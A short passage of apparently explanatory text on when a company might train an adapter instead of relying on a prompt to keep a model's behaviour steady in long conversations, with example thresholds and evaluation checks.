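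Training is worth trying if the prompt works well at first but loses most of its effect in long conversations, and neither better wording nor reminders restore it. In the example, the company should keep the prompt if reminders raise the 60% to 85%, and consider an adapter if they raise it only to 65%. The value should also be one the company wants for nearly every customer, because otherwise it would need many adapters and software to switch between them. The adapter must pass the same 600-answer test with the prompt still in place. With the adapter, the model should give steady advice after forty messages about sandwiches, reason about as well as before, and still respond to the fainting.
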